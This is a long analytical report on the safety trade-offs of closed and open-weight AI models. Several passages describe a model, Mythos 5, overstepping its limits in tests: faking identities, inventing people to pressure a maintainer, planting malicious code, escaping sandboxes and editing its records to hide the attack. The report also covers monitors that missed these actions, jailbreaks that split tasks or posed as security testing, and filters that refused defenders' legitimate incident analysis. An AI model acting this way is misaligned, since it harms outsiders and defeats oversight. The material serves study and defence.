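This is an ordinary case of first-party risk, in which the developer weighed usability against caution and made a product decision on imperfect evidence. Outsiders would not have learned from published weights that a more cautious version had existed.

### Whether newer models are safer

Anthropic built a simulated version of the tests to see how other models would behave. In each scenario, the model could complete the task only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted a run as severe if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

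The drop is large, but these results do not show steady progress. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newer models. Anthropic warns against using the figures to rank the models precisely. The software that ran the scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably inflated all the rates. The surroundings were also fake in every case where a model gave that as its justification for an attack.

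Anthropic also gave the models programming, data and infrastructure tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The fault in Mythos 5 therefore also appeared outside hacking exercises, although these tasks, too, were designed to be impossible within the rules.

### The British government's test

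On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident in its own tests. Its staff had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them across 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

AISI had given the agents internet access to reflect what a human attacker could use, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate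 with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model had worked alone.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

This activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and shut down every run within an hour. That was much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic, although the alarm came from general network monitoring and the behaviour had already gone on for three days. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July had given every tester a reason to reconsider open internet access. Anthropic had identified its three cases by 24 July but did not publish them until the 30th. AISI says it had accepted the risk of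 internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

The case also weakens Anthropic's July explanation. AISI had not told Mythos 5 that it was cut off from the internet, but the model still described the people it was targeting as invented "personas". Mistakes in AISI's prompts made some tasks look impossible within the rules, which may have pushed the model to try other routes. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

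*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's follow-up experiments, which used only simulated responses. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to the summary it kept of its earlier work. These statements suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 added, the model usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real, but it continued the attack every time the researchers let it keep working. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

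The institute then tried eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's figures for those two models were far higher, partly because AISI counted a narrower set of actions. The researchers could not tell whether the newer Claude models behaved better or were just better at noticing that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, and its successors did so much more often.

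Anthropic published its own analysis of the case the same day, 23 October. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the company judged the model's behaviour severe. AISI largely agrees with Anthropic's September conclusions, and its work is the best outside check on them so far. The check is not fully independent, because the two organisations shared findings throughout and AISI was investigating its own accident.

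METR was supposed to provide the independent view. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and AISI is also sharing its own transcripts. METR does not appear to have published the results of either investigation. On 20 October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review assesses the risk report and is based only on the report's text. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

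### Risk from outside testers

People who say a closed model is in its developer's custody usually mean the weights. Anthropic kept custody of the weights in these cases, as far as anyone has reported, but this made no difference to the victims. It had let other organisations run its models, without the usual filters, on machines those organisations had set up. Control of the models then depended on how well Irregular configured a network and whether AISI's assumptions about internet access were still correct.

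Järviniemi and colleagues point to similar incidents involving models from Google and Meta. Meta's also happened during an outside company's hacking test.

People who distrust developers' assurances often ask for more outside testing, as Dario Amodei did in his answer to the open letter on open weights. AISI's testing exposed a fault in Mythos 5 that Anthropic's checks before release had missed. But more outside testing also means more places where a powerful model runs without its filters. AISI had its accident despite considerable expertise, and commercial haste cannot explain it because AISI had no product to sell.

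Closed weights give Anthropic a way to manage this risk. It paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, then asked every organisation that tests them with reduced safeguards to commit to certain rules. Testers should run the model in a sandbox with no internet access by default, check that the sandbox is isolated before every test, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor the run as it happens. Prompts should contain instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions of the environment, because a description may be wrong. A company that publishes weights can recommend the same precautions, but people who download the model don't have to follow them.

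AISI paused its riskiest tests as well. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its work. AISI has also started using full simulations, in which another model invents every response and nothing reaches the outside world. It used this method in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which tested the model before its public release. Simulations are safer, but their results are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it may behave differently when the results are real.

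### Would the public safeguards have stopped the attacks?

Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened. In September it tested this on the three incidents it had first disclosed, using the hacking classifiers from Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. (The Fable models are the public counterparts of the Mythos models.) All the classifiers triggered near the start, while processing the instructions. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the steps in every transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session.

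For customers of those public models, then, Anthropic's claim looks right, and it is a real advantage of closed weights.

The result is less informative about the accidents themselves, because the classifiers reacted to the instructions' requests for hacking and so would have blocked the test along with the attack. A better comparison is the filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which checks whether an agent is doing something dangerous that its user did not want. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise. Anthropic concludes that the filter would have stopped two of the three attacks.

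The company also tried a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack relies heavily on monitoring models' written reasoning, and this result suggests that such a monitor also needs to judge the actions separately. After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors to block sandbox escapes as they happen, and these caught the behaviour reliably.

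Mythos 5, the model that behaved worst, does not come with the public safeguards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies it to invited partners for defensive security work, without the classifiers that protect Fable 5. Anthropic confirmed at the end of August that these partners run the model without hacking safeguards, and said it was developing rules for them similar to those for testers. AISI accurately described its test conditions as unlike those in which the public can use frontier models, but the protection that Anthropic cites covers the public version and not the one its partners use. Safety with these partners depends on whom Anthropic invites, how carefully they run the model and how much of its activity Anthropic can see.

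## Restricted access in practice: Anthropic's Mythos models and Hugging Face's defenders

Unauthorised users gained access to the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a general release. It introduced the model together with Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) puts the number of these organisations at about 40, and eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* names Apple and Goldman Sachs among them.

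Details of the breach come from a Bloomberg report that other outlets summarised. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group that talked in a private Discord channel found the model by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026) adds that one member's work as a contractor for Anthropic helped the group get in. For its guess, the group drew on leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. When Fortune published its article on 23 April, the group reportedly still had access and had been using the model ever since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

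Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

These reports contain no evidence that the group copied the model's weights. Its members could send requests and read the answers, as a customer does, while the model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Unlike a thief with the weights, they could not retrain the model, and they would lose access once someone closed the route they had used. This is an advantage of closed weights, because the developer can still correct a mistake about who gets access.

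Revoking access is easier than taking back what users have already learned. Two weeks is a long time in which someone could use a model like this to find a flaw in a bank's software, and they would still know about the flaw after losing access.

The breach mainly weakens the claim that a developer can limit access to suitable people. Anthropic chose organisations, but it doesn't choose the staff, contractors or computer systems of each organisation or vendor. The breach also somewhat weakens the claim about monitoring. If the group was active for two weeks, Anthropic either did not recognise its requests as unauthorised or did not act on them. Requests that arrive through a vendor's environment may look much like the vendor's own.

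### The shutdown of June 2026

Two months later, the US government made Anthropic shut off access to two newer models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received an export-control order at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

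The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

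This argument about marginal risk is fairly strong. If an open-weight model such as Kimi can already do what the bypass made possible, taking Fable 5 away from everyone prevents very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes people outside the company who agreed. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts were of a kind that supports defensive work. The government has not set out its own evidence in comparable detail, so it may have had reasons these critics did not know about.

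The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. The Commerce Department's letter referred to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals.

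Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

This episode is the clearest example so far of a company's ability to withdraw a closed model. Anthropic removed, the same day, a product that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Moonshot could not have done this with Kimi K2.7. If Fable 5 had contained a truly dangerous flaw, 18 days without it would have done little harm by comparison.

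The episode also shows how crude the power can be. The order concerned foreign nationals, but because Anthropic could not identify them, Americans lost access as well. Security teams lost a tool they had begun using to find and fix flaws, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse its decision. Glasswing's international partners waited longest, since the approval of 26 June covered only US organisations and Anthropic was still negotiating over the rest when the controls ended.

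A customer of a closed model therefore depends on the developer and on any government that can give the developer orders. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has since proposed a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. One of the four criteria is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do. Amazon's finding would score low on that criterion.

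### Models that would not read the evidence

Fable 5 had been available again for about two weeks when Hugging Face needed help investigating the break-in by OpenAI's test models. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions and wanted a language model to work out what the intruder had done.

Hugging Face first used commercial APIs to send leading models real attack commands, exploit code, and traces of the channels the intruder used to control its programs. The providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but its later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Anthropic had set up Fable 5 to pass blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, but this helps little when Opus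 also refuses them.

The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in mid-June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

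GLM-5.2 neither detected nor stopped the attack, contrary to what some retellings imply. But a company that knows which credentials an intruder has taken knows which ones to replace, and a delay in finding out can be harmful.

Krell, a security practitioner at Suzu Labs quoted by SC Media, ran into the same problem as Hugging Face and still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block the analysis of attack code.

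### Why a filter stops the defender

Hugging Face's explanation is that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The main difficulty is that the two may send exactly the same text. A responder may paste in a malicious script and ask what it does, and so may an attacker who has bought the script or written it badly. They differ in who they are and whose computers are involved, but a filter that reads only the request can't reliably determine either, since anyone can claim to be a defender.

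People with much more context also struggle. Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the security training institute SANS, co-wrote an analysis of the incident, and Hugging Face's team reviewed it. Lee reports that responders rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies because they could not tell the hacking test's leftover code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

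Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by blocking more than it needs to. Its classifiers block security requests that it considers harmful or ambiguous, and also some that are probably benign, as a "safety margin". A user who finds a minor jailbreak will then usually get only a harmless response from within that margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that users would find it frustrating.

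The burden of filtering falls mostly on defenders because they send far more security requests than attackers do. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and that a filter catches 99% of attackers' requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Out of a thousand requests, it will block about 50 from defenders and one from an attacker. Using the filter may still be the right choice if the attacker's request would have led to a catastrophe, but it is a poor choice if the attacker can get the same answer from a model without a filter.

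Just before the July attack, the classifier that Anthropic added to satisfy the government further widened the range of blocked requests. Hugging Face's accounts do not establish that this classifier was to blame, and Opus's refusals suggest a broader cause. Still, Moussouris had warned in June that any fix for Amazon's finding would make the model less useful to defenders. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

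### Checking the user instead of the request

Trusted access is meant to ease this trade-off, because the developer relaxes the filters only for customers it has vetted in advance.

OpenAI started its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, early in 2026. OpenAI lists malware analysis and designing detection systems among the work verified users could do with GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face was not in the scheme when it was attacked. On 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI announced that it had added the company to the scheme and admitted that the agents were its own.

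Earlier approval by OpenAI would not have fully solved the problem, because it would not have changed the filters on Anthropic's models, which were the ones that refused. A security team that wants to be sure of help has to enrol with each provider it might need.

In August, OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Blue as covering defensive work, including incident response. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for more advanced and partly offensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of a set of advanced requests, on subjects such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The Blue version of Sol responded to 2% and ordinary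 Sol to 1.5%.

On these requests, vetted members of the lower tier get almost no more help than the public does. This may not be a failure, because most defenders don't need to build exploit chains. But the figures do not show how often the Blue version would help with logs like Hugging Face's, which contained the products of exploit building.

Anthropic's scheme had only one level until October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now sets out three:

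| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

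An individual applicant shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must confirm that they use certain security measures, which for the two higher tiers include background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation of its policies. Some of these rules address the weakness that the April breach exposed, which was that approving an organisation did little to establish who was using the model.

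All three tiers include recent Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. In April Anthropic let about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview. By October an independent bug hunter could apply for a stronger Mythos model and expect an answer in two days. This suggests that a developer can widen access gradually as its controls improve, which somebody publishing weights cannot do. But many more people now have access, so safety depends more on identity checks and monitoring than it did when Anthropic knew every partner.

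Even two days is too slow during an attack, because OpenAI's agents took control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. Anthropic also warns approved users that the models may still refuse some permitted work. It generally requires users to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organisations, which gives a team handling stolen passwords a reason to hesitate.

Lee concludes, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Hugging Face similarly advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. This seems sound for companies that can afford it. It does not require abandoning filters on hosted models, and Hugging Face says explicitly that its experience is not an argument against them.

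### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

David Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. He said open models are the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities.

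Attackers can use open weights too. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would process attack code without any check on who had sent it, and it would do the same for a criminal who downloaded it. The criminal would also get the privacy that Hugging Face valued. Open weights remove an obstacle for both groups, but only defenders have a legitimate way around it, at least in principle, because they can pass an identity check.

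Attackers may also benefit sooner than defenders, as Dario Amodei argued about biology. An intruder needs one exploitable flaw, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, and a better model speeds up only some of those steps.

Delangue's best answer is that determined attackers are not waiting for an open release, because they can already jailbreak a hosted model or use an existing open one. A refusal may therefore stop only honest users. The July attack fits this view in an unusual way. The attacking models were closed and their owner had switched off the filters, so open weights did not help the attacker. The defender, however, benefited directly from an open model.

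One incident cannot settle how the benefits divide between attackers and defenders in general, and this one is unusual because few attackers have OpenAI's prototypes. It does suggest that the division depends on the task. Reading 17,000 log entries is laborious but probably requires less skill than discovering unknown flaws in a live system, so a model some way behind the best could be very useful to defenders while giving skilled attackers little that is new. As open models improve, they will help defenders read logs only a little better, but they may help attackers find flaws much better. Hugging Face's experience is therefore good evidence that GLM-5.2 was valuable to a defender in July 2026, but much weaker evidence for publishing every stronger model that follows.

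Another problem with Sacks's argument is that it would let closed developers drop any safeguard that some open model lacks, so the least careful developer of a capable model would set the standard for all of them. But if closed developers ignore open models altogether, they block defenders from answers that attackers can get from a downloaded model. Anthropic also relied on a comparison with open models when it argued that Amazon's jailbreak was harmless.

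### Capabilities that leave while the weights stay

A rival can copy some of a stronger closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In a process called distillation, the rival trains its own model on the stronger model's answers to a very large number of prompts.

Companies commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

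Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. Some prompts had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which gave the companies examples of how to think through a problem. Others had Claude grade answers so that its grades could serve as the reward in another model's training.

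Any one of these requests might look harmless. They became suspicious only because tens of thousands of similar ones arrived from coordinated accounts, a pattern that a filter examining requests individually will miss. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts, and caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

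Anthropic could see this because every request passed through systems it could monitor, which supports the claim about monitoring. The case counts heavily against the claim about limiting access, since thousands of accounts had got past a ban on a whole country. Withdrawal was only partly effective, because closing the accounts could not remove what another company's model had already learned.

The evidence for later accusations is thinner. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote to federal agencies about "industrial-scale campaigns" that used proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026). In July he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). CyberScoop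 notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations.

The dates make Fable 5 an unlikely source for most of K3's abilities. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been on general sale for less than three weeks in total because of the June shutdown. That could still be long enough to collect data for a late stage of training. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

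If the accusations are even partly right, closed models help produce the open ones that people compare them with. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if the rival publishes the weights. The first point is plausible, because a rival collecting answers about coding has no particular reason to copy the refusals, and the filters around Claude are separate systems that distillation does not reproduce. But a rival can add its own safeguards.

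Developers can make distillation harder by checking customers more strictly, but this brings back the problem that Hugging Face had. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, start-ups and security research. It has tightened verification for all three, so genuine security researchers now have to pass stricter checks too.

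## Hackers using Claude and hackers using DeepSeek

Companies that distil Claude want to copy its abilities. Most other people who misuse a model want it to do work for them, and they can choose between closed models and open ones. In 2025 and 2026, developers and security companies gave enough detail about attackers' use of each kind for a rough comparison.

The comparison depends on where the model was running, because open-weight models can run on a provider's computers too. DeepSeek sells access to its models through an API, as do cloud companies that host them. Only someone who runs the weights on their own computers escapes the provider's monitoring altogether. A headline about hackers using DeepSeek therefore doesn't show that published weights helped them.

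### Espionage through Claude Code

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

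Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and then mostly approved or rejected the next stage, making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary of the case. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. These figures measure only effort. People also decided what to steal, and they had to check Claude's work because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

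Claude's safety training should have made it refuse. In 2025 the attackers got round this by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the work into pieces that each looked legitimate. Anthropic's filters later blocked a real defender, Hugging Face, in 2026.

The volume of activity eventually exposed the group. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic gives no date for the group's first request, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took, but it concedes that the attackers went unnoticed long enough to launch their campaign. After detecting them, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, during which it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations "as appropriate" and passed information to the authorities.

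This is good evidence that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use. Each victim could see at most the attack on itself, while Anthropic could see attacks on about 30 organisations and connect them. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, nobody would have been able to do this.

But the bans came after some of the intrusions had succeeded, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder who already has access to a company's network. The warnings probably helped the victims more than the bans did.

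Outsiders have to take much of this account on trust. The report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could look for in their own logs. Anthropic published such traces for several cases in its next large report.

### A month on stolen keys

That report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most informative case about monitoring involves a single French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with political motives. In the spring of 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and companies that supply their software.

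Throughout the month-long campaign, the hacktivist accessed Claude only with API keys stolen from other customers. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request, and the provider uses it to identify which account to charge. Customers sometimes leave these keys where strangers can find them. The hacktivist collected exposed keys and switched between them, which mixed the malicious requests in with those of the rightful owners.

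Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included details of party donors and members, student applications from minors, and about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this data with data from older breaches to build a search service on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic cut off the hacktivist's use of Claude but could not take back what the hacktivist had already published.

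Identity checks, the basis of trusted access, would not have solved this problem, because someone using a stolen key looks like a real customer, possibly a carefully vetted one. Anthropic says that some groups now try to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access schemes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed. This is some evidence that Anthropic can keep its models secure, although in April a small group had reached Mythos Preview by guessing its address.

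Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking spy who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The spy took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Monitoring a closed model does not guarantee that the provider will intervene before serious harm occurs.

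All the hackers in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, and points to the stronger safeguards on those models. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 went on sale only in June and was then unavailable for 18 days, so attackers had little time to work on it before the end of August.

### Propaganda on ChatGPT

Developers also ban people who use their models for covert propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The Iranian operators also used VPNs.

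The Russians ran a supposed research organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that it employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

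However, the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior rather than to produce propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create the campaign's content.

OpenAI learned about activities elsewhere from the operators' internal reports. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that these reports revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A provider's logs can therefore be valuable even when its model contributed little to the harm. But the operators could have written their reports in a word processor, so losing ChatGPT probably did not slow them down much.

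In the Iranian campaign, operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers. The first article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. The campaign had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI announced the bans, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start.

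OpenAI shared what it knew about both campaigns with the authorities. It said the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI had made some of the work easier. If so, ChatGPT added fairly little risk, and the main benefit of monitoring was the information it provided.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that, in an earlier case, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. From the reports in its logs, OpenAI learned about what it called a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

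### An attacker who used DeepSeek's own service

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker working from Zhuhai, China. The hacker connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model issue commands and carry out long tasks, and gave it instructions through Telegram. In one session on 7 May, the model chose types of software to attack, looked for vulnerable computers and tried to break in. Unit 42 found no instructions from the hacker after the first one.

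None of the attacks that DeepSeek ran by itself succeeded. The hacker also attacked by more conventional means, and succeeded in taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, likewise describes the campaign's impact as limited. Unit 42 considers the automated attempts a near miss, because the targets' settings happened to block them and other targets might have had weaker settings.

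The configuration files show that the hacker sent requests to DeepSeek's own API rather than running the weights privately. DeepSeek could therefore have screened the requests and closed the account, just as Anthropic could with Claude, so the case is not a straightforward example of the danger of open weights. Unit 42 mentions no action by DeepSeek, but says that OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and that OpenAI had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 got in touch.

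The main difference between these cases was that one provider intervened and the other apparently did not. A company could run a closed model just as permissively, so monitoring depends on who holds the weights and whether they want to do it.

Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because it had minimal safety controls and those of Western providers got in the way. This is plausible, particularly given OpenAI's account. The evidence about Claude is weaker, because the hacker's Claude Code history contained only ten entries, made up of routine checks and one request to install software, and no refusals to attack anyone. Convenience may also have mattered as much as guardrails, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and the hacker had to reach it through an intermediary.

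A closed model may have contributed to the attacks that succeeded. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, full access to folders used for developing attacks, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns "notable". Unit 42 could not determine what Codex did there because the hacker had turned off local storage of its responses. OpenAI's own records might show what it did, since that setting did not affect them.

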